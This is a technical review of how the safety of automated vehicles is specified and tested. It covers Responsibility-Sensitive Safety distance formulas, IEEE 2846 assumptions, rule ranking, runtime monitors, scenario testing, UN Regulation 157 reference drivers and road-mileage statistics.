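What RSS requires of a car near pedestrians depends on who has priority on each type of road. On a residential street, pedestrians have priority and cars must be ready to yield. At a crossing where the pedestrian has a red light, a car may assume that people will stay on the pavement, so it can drive at normal speed. If someone steps out anyway, the car must stop if it can, but if it is too late to stop and the car hits them, the car is not responsible under RSS. A car can therefore follow all five rules and still violate the earlier safety goal, "The vehicle shall not collide with a pedestrian." Society accepts the same limit for human drivers but has not necessarily accepted it for driverless cars.

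### The safe following distance and the proper response

The rule about running into others from behind is the easiest to put into mathematics. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes hard while the rear car is still accelerating. The rear car then needs a gap of at least

d = v₁t + ½at² + (v₁ + at)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. The terms are:

- v₁t + ½at² is the distance the rear car covers during its response time t, if it starts at speed v₁ and accelerates at a.
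- (v₁ + at)²/(2b) is its braking distance from the higher speed it has then reached, where b is the weakest braking it may apply.
- v₂²/(2B) is the braking distance of the front car, which starts at speed v₂, where B is the hardest braking the rear car has to expect.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during it, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The result depends heavily on how well the rear car brakes:

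| | Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Distance during the response time | 10.3 m | 10.3 m |
| Rear car's braking distance | 55.1 m | 36.8 m |
| Front car's braking distance (subtracted) | 25.0 m | 25.0 m |
| Safe following distance | about 40 m | about 22 m |

RSS defines a similar safe distance sideways. Cars side by side on a highway are always too close lengthways, so RSS calls a situation dangerous only when two cars are too close in both directions. Each car must then make a proper response, which depends on which of the two distances became unsafe last. If the lengthways distance did, the rear car may keep accelerating at up to a during the response time, and must then brake at b or more until the distance is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than B. If the sideways distance did, both cars must stop moving towards each other.

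The safety proof follows from these definitions. Every collision begins with a dangerous situation, and when the situation first becomes dangerous, there is still just enough room for the proper response to work. A car that starts at a safe distance and always responds properly will therefore never hit the car in front, as long as that car brakes no harder than B and does not reverse. If all road users comply, there are no collisions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the lengthways part with the theorem prover KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, and extended the proof to executable code.

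Even with a correct proof, the guarantee holds on a real road only if someone has chosen suitable values for b, B and the other parameters, simple equations of motion describe the vehicles well enough, the rules cover every situation, and perception supplies true positions and speeds.

### Who sets the numbers

The formula leaves open how hard a car should expect others to brake. At 20 m/s, a 40-metre gap is two seconds and a 22-metre gap is just over one. With cars 4.5 metres long, a lane could carry about 1,600 cars an hour at the longer distance and 2,700 at the shorter. A company that assumes strong brakes gets a car that fits better into dense traffic. But if the rear car follows at 22 metres and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, the rear car hits it at about 28 km/h even if it carries out the proper response perfectly.

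Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a higher B covers more cases but makes driving more defensive, until the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. They want regulators to set the values, with different ones for wet or icy roads. According to *VLM-CASE* (2026), calibration studies found that values matching average human behaviour may be too bold for bad conditions and too cautious for normal ones.

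The values for pedestrians involve bigger assumptions. In an example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a person standing on a residential road reacts within half a second and accelerates and brakes at 2 m/s², so the car has to keep only 50 centimetres clear around the person. This assumes that someone who starts walking will notice the danger and stop, which a child chasing a ball may not do. For a person running at 10 km/h, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state a distance of roughly 15 metres, although the same values give only about 5.

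IEEE 2846 is the industry's attempt to agree on such assumptions. The international engineering association IEEE published the standard in April 2022 (IEEE, 2022), and an amendment followed in 2025. In an overview of the standard, IEEE (2022) defines "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as technically possible and having "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For a set of common situations, the standard lists the quantities that developers must assume to be limited. When the automated vehicle is behind another vehicle, the listed quantity is the braking of the vehicle ahead. Where a pedestrian may cross, the list includes the person's walking speed, turning speed and reaction time.

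The standard gives these limits as symbols, without values, and the speeds reported in the accompanying literature review vary widely. Average walking speeds at crossings were about 1.5 to 1.9 m/s, one study of jaywalkers found a maximum of 4.6 m/s, and the highest value for a running jaywalker was 12.4 m/s, about the top speed of the fastest sprinters. In the 2.8 seconds that the car in the earlier example needed to stop, these people would cover about 4 to 5 metres, 13 metres and 35 metres respectively. The width of the strip beside the road that the car has to monitor therefore depends on the value chosen.

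The overview calls IEEE 2846 the only standard with a framework for acceptable risk, but the standard does not set numerical values for its assumptions. Two cars can both comply while one keeps a following distance of 22 metres and the other 40. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, describes ways to find and validate values, but IEEE states that complying with it does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. In January 2022, the overview found only two such values in regulation. A United Nations rule on automated lane keeping treated any need to brake harder than 5 m/s² as an emergency, and German rules allowed the assumption that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². With the German figure, the 22-metre distance in the example increases to 27 metres.

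### Whether simple equations of motion are enough

Defenders of RSS point out that it does not predict what other drivers will do. According to *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023), RSS treats each vehicle as a black box and imposes a contract on its behaviour. Limits on braking and acceleration are easier to justify than a model of how a driver thinks.

However, in a project that Intel, Mobileye's parent company, funded to validate RSS, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found a case that the formula misses. The original proof assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear car. If, in the example above, the rear car instead brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at only 4, the formula gives a safe distance of zero, because the rear car would come to rest first. But the rear car is still accelerating when the front car begins to slow, and without a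 gap of nearly 2 metres it would hit the front car before either had stopped. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* adds a term to the formula for this case.

Varying road conditions are a bigger problem. For two cars at 25 m/s, Koopman and colleagues calculated safe distances from 1.4 metres to 727 metres, depending on how well each can brake. The highest value applies when the rear car may be on ice and the front car has excellent grip. The two cars can have such different grip on the same stretch of road if one car's tyres run in a cleared track and the other's do not. A car that always kept the worst-case distance would be useless in ordinary traffic. No fixed distance covers every case, because a falling boulder can stop the front car faster than any brakes, and a cargo spill can make the road slippery during an emergency stop.

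Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the ODD into many small parts, which they call micro-ODDs, such as flat dry highway at 54 to 56 mph. Engineers prove the car safe within each part, using the worst values that can occur there, and the car estimates which part it is in. If a ball rolls into the street, for example, the car would switch to a part in which it drives very slowly, because a child may follow. They concede that this may look like just moving the uncertainty around. The division does separate what engineers can prove from what the car has to estimate, but the proof is of no use if the car notices a change, such as ice on the road, too late.

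### When rules conflict

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed RSS so that its proper responses cannot contradict one another. A car works out its response to every other road user separately, and by obeying the strictest resulting limit on its acceleration, it obeys them all. Small changes to the rules can destroy this property. If RSS also required a car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, the car might have to accelerate for the vehicle behind and brake for the one in front at the same time.

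RSS can avoid such conflicts partly because it leaves out much of what people expect from a driver, such as making progress. When engineers add these expectations as rules, conflicts soon appear. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) give the example of a broken-down vehicle blocking the lane, which a car that must stay in its lane can never pass. Engineers could write an exception for this case, but Halder and colleagues consider it cumbersome and often intractable to list every combination of conflicting rules in advance. Instead, they rank the rules, and the car chooses the path that does best on the most important rule, using lower rules only to break ties. In the example, the best path leaves the lane, avoids a collision and then returns.

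A more flexible form of ranking is the "rulebook", which can leave the order of some rules open. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) described it in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* and used it on nuTonomy's self-driving cars. A ranking alone does not help a car that looks only a few seconds ahead. In an example from *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a car is overtaking a long truck on a two-lane road as it approaches a no-overtaking sign. It is breaking no rule yet, but by the time it reaches the sign it can no longer get back into its lane.

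Someone also has to rank the rules. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) formalised 19 rules, which allow more than 10³⁵ possible orders. The researchers sorted them into seven groups, with collision avoidance near the top and comfort at the bottom, and compared the results with a data set in which people had chosen between pairs of driving paths in 92 situations. They left out the rules on progress and comfort because of limits in the data. Their ranking matched people's preferences 80.9% of the time. This is a good result, since an individual's choices typically match the overall preference only about 84% of the time, but that disagreement also means there is no single human standard for the rules to capture.

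In one disagreement, several pedestrians came close to the car. The ranking favoured swerving to keep more distance, but most people wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. When Chang and colleagues fitted a separate ranking to each situation, agreement rose to about 86%, although they scored these rankings on the same choices they had used to fit them. By contrast, *DriveCombo* (2026), a benchmark with two to five conflicting traffic rules per question, marks answers against one fixed order. That order puts pedestrians' lives first and ranks traffic lights above signs and signs above defensive driving.

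The wording of a single rule also matters. Chang and colleagues first required the whole car to stay on the correct side of the road, then only its centre. This changed the preferred path in 69 cases and the rule that decided the outcome in 171, but overall agreement with people fell by only two percentage points. A formal rule removes ambiguity for the computer, but engineers still have to decide which of several precise versions people mean.

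### Several road users at once

RSS considers road users in pairs, which keeps the calculation simple but can leave nobody responsible for a crash. For example, a car may be following another at a safe distance when the one in front swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle hidden from the car behind. The following car may be unable to stop in time, because even very hard braking from 30 m/s takes 45 metres, more than drivers commonly leave on a highway. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let the following car assume that the car ahead is keeping a safe distance, so it breaks no rule if it hits the stationary vehicle. The car that swerved broke a rule but was not involved in the collision.

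RSS can also assign responsibility to the wrong party. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) argues that a driver may depart from the proper response in a way that helps others, and RSS would still count this against the driver. One alternative is to divide responsibility by degree, as *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does using the Shapley value, based on how the outcome would have changed if each party had acted differently. This method accounts for what each party was able to do, for instance when a slippery road leaves one with a 20% chance of failing to stop and another with a 60% chance.

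Traffic law often does not settle who should go first. *Decision Making in Urban Traffic* (2025) notes that the law gives only indefinite precedence at yield signs and uncontrolled intersections, and models these encounters with game theory, in which each driver's best move depends on what the others do. *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2026) trains a model to estimate how much each road user contributes to keeping everyone safe, depending on the context. This may fit real traffic better than a fixed rule, but the allocation is then itself a learned function, and engineers again have no written specification to check it against.

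### Checking the rules while driving

To enforce a rule, the car has to check it continually. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* describes the usual arrangement, called a simplex architecture. A planner of any kind drives the car while a separate module checks a condition, such as whether the gap to the car in front exceeds d. If the gap becomes too small, the module hands control to a simple program that carries out the proper response, then returns control to the planner once the gap is safe again. Engineers then don't have to verify the planner to prove that the car follows the rule, which is a major advantage when the planner is a neural network.

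Formal driving rules still depend on what the perception system detects. RSS would have required the car in Tempe to brake for a person who had entered the road at a safe distance, even outside a crosswalk, but the car's software did not recognise the danger in time. IEEE 2846 does not cover perception errors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on at least two independent sensing subsystems to detect each object, which works only if the subsystems seldom fail together.

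Run-time monitors can also check perception. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) write rules that compare a network's internal representation of the current scene with those of reference scenes, instead of translating sensor data into statements such as "a pedestrian is in the lane". They tested this on robot manipulation tasks, not on cars.

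The Connected Dependability Cage, from Clausthal University of Technology in Germany, is a current example for road vehicles. In its original form, one part computes which actions are safe in the current scene and another checks the car's output against them. The system also calculates a Safe Zone around the car from its speed, steering angle, braking distance and size. Earlier versions checked this zone for obstacles. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, use it to check perception instead. A Function Monitor compares the outputs of different perception models inside the zone, and an Anomaly Monitor checks for scenes unlike the training data. Either can trigger an emergency stop.

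Aslam and colleagues tested both monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a parking lot. In the first test, they put a box with a picture of a car on it in the road. The camera model classified it as a truck, the lidar model did not recognise a vehicle, and the Function Monitor stopped the car when the box entered the Safe Zone. In the second test, the Anomaly Monitor stopped the car for a person lying on the road, a posture missing from the training data. After retraining on the recorded scene, the perception model recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm.

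Aslam and colleagues did not measure error rates in these demonstrations, and they have not yet tested the planned switch to a non-AI backup perception system. The design calls for a majority vote among perception models, but the test car had only two. A disagreement between them could show that something was wrong, but not which model was right. If both had missed the same person, the Function Monitor would have found no disagreement and raised no alarm.

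## The view that behaviour must be shown in scenarios

Unlike refinement and formal rules, which begin with a written statement of what the car must do, scenario-based demonstration begins with the whole vehicle in traffic. Its advocates describe a situation, such as another car cutting in on a motorway, put the vehicle into it on a track or in a simulator, and judge how it behaves. Driving tests work in much the same way. An examiner may check learners' eyesight and knowledge of the rules, but learners must also drive to get a licence.

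Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, want to measure behavioural safety, which they define as the absence of unreasonable risk from a vehicle's unsafe responses to, and interaction with, the traffic around it. In their view, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 concentrate on the vehicle and miss this interaction. This slightly understates the scope of ISO 21448, which covers decisions that other road users do not expect. Their method has an advantage for learned functions because it treats the vehicle as a black box, so testers can apply it even to an end-to-end network.

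### Why lists fail when several road users interact

As the number of road users increases, the number of possible situations grows faster than anyone can write requirements for them. Suppose five road users surround a car at a junction, and each can wait, go straight on, turn left or turn right. A list with one entry for each road user and action has 20 entries, but there are 4⁵, or 1,024, joint situations. The right response to a cyclist who goes straight on may depend on whether the van behind her is turning.

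Other road users also react to the car. If an automated car always keeps a generous following distance, other drivers are encouraged to move into the gap, and each time the car drops back, it opens a new one. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) compares the situation to chess, in which a player controls only their own moves and has to anticipate the replies. Liu and colleagues want a car to allow for the driver behind when it brakes hard, and to avoid lingering in another driver's blind spot, where a cut-in is more likely. A requirement on the car's response to cut-ins would not cover lingering in the blind spot, because that mistake comes before the cut-in begins.

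The same perception error can be harmless in one scenario and fatal in another. Placing a car half a metre too far to the left hardly matters when the car is 80 metres ahead on an otherwise empty road. When the car is alongside and drifting towards the lane marking, the same error can change whether the system brakes. A single error limit for both cases would be too strict for the first or too loose for the second.

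A car can meet some requirements individually but not always together. Engineers may require it to leave 1.5 metres when passing a cyclist, stay on its side of a solid line and avoid holding up traffic. On a wide street it can do all three, but on a narrow street it has to break at least one requirement. Sifakis makes a related distinction between goals that a vehicle must maintain at all times, such as avoiding collisions, and goals that it completes, such as reaching a destination. A car that stays parked can meet the first kind without meeting the second.

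Finally, the requirements leave out some of what people want. A car that stops in a queue across the exit of a fire station may meet all its component requirements, and nobody notices the omission until a fire engine needs to leave.

Some of these reasons count more than others against written requirements. Contracts can make an error limit depend on the situation, and a ranking of rules can settle many conflicts. Refinement helps less with people's reactions and unwritten expectations, because engineers would first have to know how people will respond and what they want. Whether demonstration does better depends on how testers build the scenarios and who judges the result.

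### From a sentence to a test that runs

A traffic situation described in words leaves too much open for a simulator, while a list of exact positions and speeds covers only one event. PEGASUS, a German research project, therefore introduced levels of description. Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC*, distinguish four, which for a cut-in could look like this:

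| Level | What it contains | Illustrative cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A description in ordinary language | Another car moves into the gap in front of the automated car. |
| Abstract | The same situation in a formal language | Car B starts in the lane to the left of car A and ends in A's lane, ahead of A. |
| Logical | Parameters with ranges | B enters the lane 5 to 50 m ahead of A and moves sideways at 0.5 to 2 m/s. |
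| Concrete | One value for each parameter | A drives at 30 m/s and B at 20 m/s. B enters the lane 14 m ahead, moving sideways at 1.5 m/s. |

Engineers, regulators and police officers can discuss the functional description and a computer can run the concrete one, but it is difficult to translate one into the other without changing the meaning. Many scenario languages avoid this problem by making the tester specify how each vehicle moves. OpenSCENARIO DSL, from the standards body ASAM, lets the tester state only what must be true at certain moments. In an overtaking scenario described by Bartocci and colleagues, one car starts 10 to 20 metres behind another in the same lane, moves to the lane on its left, gets up to 10 metres ahead and ends 5 to 10 metres ahead in the original lane. The tester does not specify when the car changes lanes or how fast it drives.

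RoadLogic fills in the details that a scenario description leaves out. It translates the description into a sequence of stages with conditions, and a logic solver finds a rough plan that satisfies them all. A motion planner then turns the plan into paths that real vehicles could follow. Because these paths may depart from the plan, a monitor checks the finished simulation against the original description, and RoadLogic discards runs that do not match. Bartocci and colleagues obtained matching simulations within minutes, but their vehicles all start from a standstill, which is unrealistic for a motorway cut-in.

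Testers also need to decide which situations to describe. ISO 34502 provides a framework for scenario-based testing that complements ISO 21448. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chandra Shekar and Arab, 2025) starts from the hazard analysis of ISO 26262, so that each scenario traces back to a hazard and a safety goal. Its six scenario types include a cut-in, a lead vehicle that stops suddenly and a child who runs out from between parked vehicles. A language model turns each description into code for the driving simulator CARLA. An evaluation of 200 generated scenarios found 91.5% agreement between the code and the intended meaning. Meaning can therefore get lost between a hazard and its test, much as it does between a safety goal and a component requirement, and a tester who does not check for this may wrongly believe that a hazard has a test.

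### Counting the cut-ins

In a cut-in where the automated car keeps a constant speed until it reacts, five numbers describe the other car: its speed, its distance ahead, its distance to the side, its sideways speed and how hard it brakes after changing lanes. With ten values for each number, there are 100,000 concrete scenarios. At one second per run, a single simulator would finish them in about 28 hours.

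With three other cars, each with its own five numbers, there are 10¹⁵ scenarios. Running in parallel, 10,000 simulators would need 10¹¹ seconds, or about 3,200 years, and the developers would have to start again whenever the software changed. Weather, road curvature and pedestrians would add more parameters. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) call this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality, its usual name in statistics.

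Testers can set themselves the easier goal of covering each value instead of each combination. Ten well-chosen runs are then enough to cover all ten values of all 15 parameters. But coverage measured this way can make the testing look much more thorough than it is. Chandra Shekar and Arab divide five parameters of an encounter with a pedestrian or cyclist into 7, 5, 8, 9 and 6 values, which makes 15,120 combinations. They report 100% coverage from more than 1,000 runs. But their index counts each parameter separately, so nine runs could have achieved the same score, and 1,000 runs cover less than 7% of the combinations. They also tested 87% of the combinations they had identified as critical, which is a more informative figure.

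The ranges matter as much as the count, because full coverage of a range provides no evidence about what happens outside it. In this scheme, pedestrians and cyclists move at no more than 2.5 m/s, although one of the scenarios involves a running child. The literature reviewed for IEEE 2846 contains much higher speeds.

Random sampling supports a more defensible claim about the combinations. After a million random runs without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about three combinations in a million fail. With three other cars, three billion combinations could still fail. The runs do not measure how often a car would meet those combinations on the road, which supporters of simulation try to estimate with statistical methods for rare events.

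Search methods use the result of one run to choose the next. If the smallest gap between the cars shrinks when the other car moves sideways faster, the program tries a still higher sideways speed, until it finds a collision or stops making progress. In *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles*, Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026) studied tests from three such programs, which had bent virtual roads to try to push a lane-keeping system out of its lane. From more than 32,000 tests, they selected 6,122, half of which had succeeded, and trained classifiers to predict a test's outcome. Predictions were best when the classifiers used both the road's shape and the vehicle's behaviour, which suggests that a tester who looks at either alone will miss some failures.

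Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues present this as a way to predict results without running the tests. However, the vehicle's behaviour is known only during or after a run. The better predictions may therefore help a developer decide which old tests to repeat after a software update, but they cannot rank tests that no vehicle has driven.

A search that finds a collision gives the developer a definite fault to repair, but if it finds none, the car may be safe or the program may have looked in the wrong place. Searching only for extreme situations could also be a mistake. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

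### What a demonstration can find

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, applied the method to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. They tested 14 competencies in simulation, such as following a car, turning left across traffic and responding to a pedestrian.

For the cut-in, they extracted 11,701 real examples from a public data set. They rated each possible cut-in by the minimum braking that would prevent a collision and compared this with how hard human drivers had braked. A case was high-risk if it needed braking that only the hardest-braking 1% of drivers had reached. They excluded cases that needed harder braking than any driver had used. This left 36 test cases, weighted towards high risk, and they ran each three times. A collision in any run counted as a failure.

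Autoware passed all 36 cut-in cases but failed 8 of the 14 competencies. It never hit a person at a crosswalk, but when people crossed elsewhere, it hit them in 79% of runs. The car in Tempe had also failed to cope with a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. Liu and colleagues caution that Autoware may not perform as well as commercial systems such as Waymo's, so these results don't show how the cars now carrying passengers would perform.

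A person looks much the same at a crosswalk and 50 metres away from it, so a test of pedestrian detection on single images might not have revealed the difference in the system's behaviour. This supports the case for demonstration in scenarios. But a developer cannot tell from a collision count whether the system failed to detect the person, predicted their path wrongly or planned badly. Written requirements for each part would help locate the fault.

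The cut-in result should be read with more caution. By the testers' measure, Autoware overreacted in 81% of the cases, but it passed because it did not collide. The scenario had no vehicle behind Autoware, so braking too hard could not cause a rear-end collision. The other car followed a set path at constant speed, whatever Autoware did. The test therefore left out other people's reactions, which are one of the main reasons for preferring scenarios to lists.

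A common weakness of scripted scenarios is that the surrounding vehicles do not respond to the vehicle being tested. Drivers adapt continuously to traffic, perceived risk and one another, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* (2026), and developers need models of this behaviour to test against. Liu and colleagues therefore do not regard predetermined scenarios as sufficient, and add a second test in simulated traffic where the surrounding vehicles respond.

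### Every scenario needs a pass criterion

Demonstration can replace written requirements only if testers can recognise acceptable behaviour without a written description of it. A human examiner can sometimes do this, for example by failing a learner who stops across the exit of a fire station even if the assessment form does not mention fire stations. But nobody can watch 100,000 simulated cut-ins, let alone 10¹⁵, so a program has to evaluate them, and it will check only the criteria someone has written into it.

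That makes a pass criterion a requirement on the whole vehicle. It is simpler than a chain of component requirements, since one criterion can apply to every cut-in and stays valid when the developer replaces the camera. But it can be wrong or incomplete, like any other requirement. Even "no collision" leaves testers to decide which collisions to excuse, because a car cannot avoid all of them.

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h on roads without pedestrians or cyclists. The system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The regulation provides several ways to determine which collisions were preventable, and these can give different results for the same cut-in by another vehicle.

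In the concrete scenario from the earlier table, the automated car drives at 30 m/s and the other car at 20 m/s, so the gap closes at 10 m/s. The other car starts in the middle of its lane and moves sideways at 1.5 m/s. It is 14 metres ahead of the automated car when the outside of its front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking.

The first criterion uses time to collision, the time until impact if both vehicles keep their speed and course. If the gap closes at speed v, the system must avoid the collision whenever the time to collision at that moment is more than

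v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds.

This limit comes from the same braking arithmetic as the stopping distance in the pedestrian example. The car has 0.35 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² until it is no faster than the car ahead. For a closing speed v of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 11.8 metres, so the system must avoid the collision at 14 metres. The rule applies only if the other car keeps its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, the movement of a car 1.8 metres wide would be visible for 0.05 seconds longer than required.

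An annex to the regulation describes two reference drivers, mathematical models of a "competent and careful" human. If the model driver can avoid a collision in simulation, the collision counts as preventable. In Model 1, the driver notices the cut-in when the other car is 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, 0.75 seconds to begin braking and another 0.6 seconds to reach full deceleration of about 7.6 m/s². In the example, braking starts 0.63 seconds after the tyre reaches the reference line. By then the gap has shrunk by 6.3 metres, and the driver needs about another 9.5 metres to match the other car's speed. If the gap starts at 14 metres, the cars collide with a speed difference of about 19 km/h.

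Model 2 checks whether the two paths are likely to meet and brakes in proportion to the danger. It reacts as soon as the sideways movement begins and brakes about 0.65 seconds earlier than Model 1, which is enough to avoid the collision.

| Criterion | What happens at 14 m | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision rule | The gap exceeds the limit of 11.8 m | The system must avoid the collision |
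| Model 1 | The model driver would need about 16 m | Unpreventable |
| Model 2 | The model driver brakes in time | Preventable |

Under the United Nations regulation, the models are guidance and automated systems are expected to avoid some collisions that humans cannot, so these verdicts do not make the regulation contradictory. But a tester who relied on Model 1 alone would excuse a crash that the time-to-collision rule prohibits.

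### How much the criterion changes the result

De Gelder and Op den Camp measured such differences on a larger scale. They took 362 cut-ins that drones had filmed on German motorways and simulated each with ten different starting gaps, which gave 3,620 runs. In place of an automated car, they used four driver models: one that brakes only at the regulation's time-to-collision limit, the two reference drivers, and one that follows RSS. They counted failures under three criteria. One of these, the brake threat number, measures how close a car is to the point where braking can no longer prevent a collision.

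| Driver model | Collisions | Time to collision below 1 s | Brake threat number above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes at the regulation's limit | 349 | 2,249 | 2,481 |
| Model 1 | 538 | 457 | 677 |
| Model 2 | 387 | 205 | 476 |
| RSS | 266 | 157 | 329 |

Depending on the driver and the criterion, between 4% and 69% of the same cut-ins count as failures. The order changes as well. Model 1 has the most collisions, but by the other two criteria the driver that brakes at the regulation's limit is by far the worst, because it often avoids a crash with almost nothing to spare. RSS does best in every column. (A model can have more collisions than low times to collision because some cars hit it from the side without ever being in front of it.)

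The way testers simplify a scenario can also change the result. De Gelder and Op den Camp compared runs based on recorded movements with runs based on a few parameters. When they assumed that the other car changes lanes instantly, most driver models failed in cases they had handled in the original, since they had less time to react. But in scenarios where the car ahead brakes, a simplification like the regulation's missed many failures that the recorded movements had produced. A developer could pass such a test because the parameters had smoothed out the dangerous part of the manoeuvre. De Gelder and Op den Camp recommend that the regulation require manufacturers to justify their choice of parameters.

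### Testing the reference drivers against people

A reference driver is an attractive criterion because it replaces an arbitrary limit with something people understand. The survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) separates two qualities the driver needs. A careful driver recognises a risk in time, and a competent driver handles the vehicle well once the risk is there. A careless reference driver would let risky vehicles pass, while an overcautious one would make vehicles drive too cautiously to be useful.

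*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) reports that the regulation's models have both faults. The researchers took 38 cut-ins in which the driver had braked and narrowly avoided a crash, from a large American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving with cameras and radar. They reconstructed the movements of both vehicles and replaced the driver's reaction with each model's. Without any reaction, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a collision.

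Model 1 braked in 34 events, and in 27 of these it braked later than the human did. The median difference was half a second. Model 1 crashed three times, and each crash involved a car that moved sideways quickly, as in the 14-metre example. It takes the same time to react however fast the other car is coming across, whereas people seem to respond to the urgency. Model 2 did not crash. It braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events, and over all events it was earlier by a median of 0.7 seconds. In one case it braked for a vehicle two lanes away.

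The comparison of crashes is biased in the human drivers' favour, because Olleja and colleagues selected only events in which the driver had not crashed. They also excluded drivers who had been distracted or had steered out of danger. The timing of braking is better evidence than the crash record. The sample contained many young drivers, and Olleja and colleagues believe it was closer to average drivers, or even worse ones, than to careful and competent ones. If so, a good reference driver should have braked earlier than most of these people, but Model 1 braked later.

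The consequences are harder to judge for Model 2. It may slow down for a slight drift that a sensible driver would ignore, and so avoid a sudden cut-in that no human could have avoided. An automated car would then have to meet a higher standard than a careful driver, which some regulators might welcome. But if developers built cars to imitate the model, those cars could brake for harmless movements in the next lane, and the drivers behind would have to react.

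Reference driver models can also be wrong about how other people will respond. *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (2025) used Model 2 to rate how dangerous assisted lane changes in live traffic were for the following car. It notes that drivers tend to accept a smaller gap for a while after a lane change, so their braking may differ from the model's.

### The "competent and careful" driver in 2026

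The United Nations has since moved from regulating lane keeping to regulating automated driving in general. UN News (2026) reported that the global rules adopted in June 2026 require an automated driving system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The matching draft regulation, provisionally number 185, still awaits final acceptance. The United Nations (2026) received the draft on July 28 and issued a notice setting a six-month period for objections.

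The new rules give less detail on how to measure such a driver. The Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted them said the drafts rely more on manufacturers' safety management, safety cases and monitoring on the road than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A session report records his explanation. It was published with the *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the negotiations.

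That left manufacturers to work out what "competent and careful" means. On May 31, 2026, the United Kingdom proposed an addition to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) saying that manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the concept, taking national differences into account. They could use a reference driver or a behaviour-based approach. A revised proposal for the document describes the driver as a "general concept and technology-neutral comparator". It allows manufacturers to combine approaches, treats none as better by default, and calls for care in selecting and interpreting data on human drivers.

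There are good reasons for this flexibility. The lane-keeping regulation set Model 1's reaction times before anyone had published a test of the model on real near-crashes, and other models may suit a city street better than a motorway. But a pass no longer means the same thing for every manufacturer. One manufacturer could judge the 14-metre cut-in by a driver like Model 1 and another by a driver like Model 2. If the authorities accepted both explanations, the first could treat a collision as unpreventable while the second would have to treat it as a failure.

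## The view that simulation and digital twins can carry most of the proof

After setting its pass criteria, a manufacturer must still show how its car performs in far more traffic situations than anyone can stage on a test track. Supporters of simulation want to produce most of that evidence on computers. They start from a calculation that road testing, even with a very large fleet, can prove only a limited amount about rare crashes.

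### What road miles can prove

Suppose people die in crashes involving an ADS at an average rate of r per mile. The probability that a fleet drives n miles without a death is then e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. A developer whose cars have driven n miles without a death can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. In the United States, about 1.1 people die per 100 million miles of driving, so a developer needs about 270 million miles without a death to show that an ADS is no worse. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) made this kind of calculation well known.

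Even a good system would often fail the test:

| True death rate of the ADS | Expected deaths in 270 million miles | Chance of no deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 3 | 5% |
| Half | 1.5 | 23% |
| One tenth | 0.3 | 74% |

A single death raises the mileage needed to about 430 million. Small fleets make this mileage even harder for truck companies to reach. Urtasun, the founder and chief executive of the self-driving truck company Waabi, estimates in *Simulator realism* (2025) that a human-driven truck covers at most 100,000 miles a year, so 1,000 trucks would need 2.7 years to drive 270 million miles.

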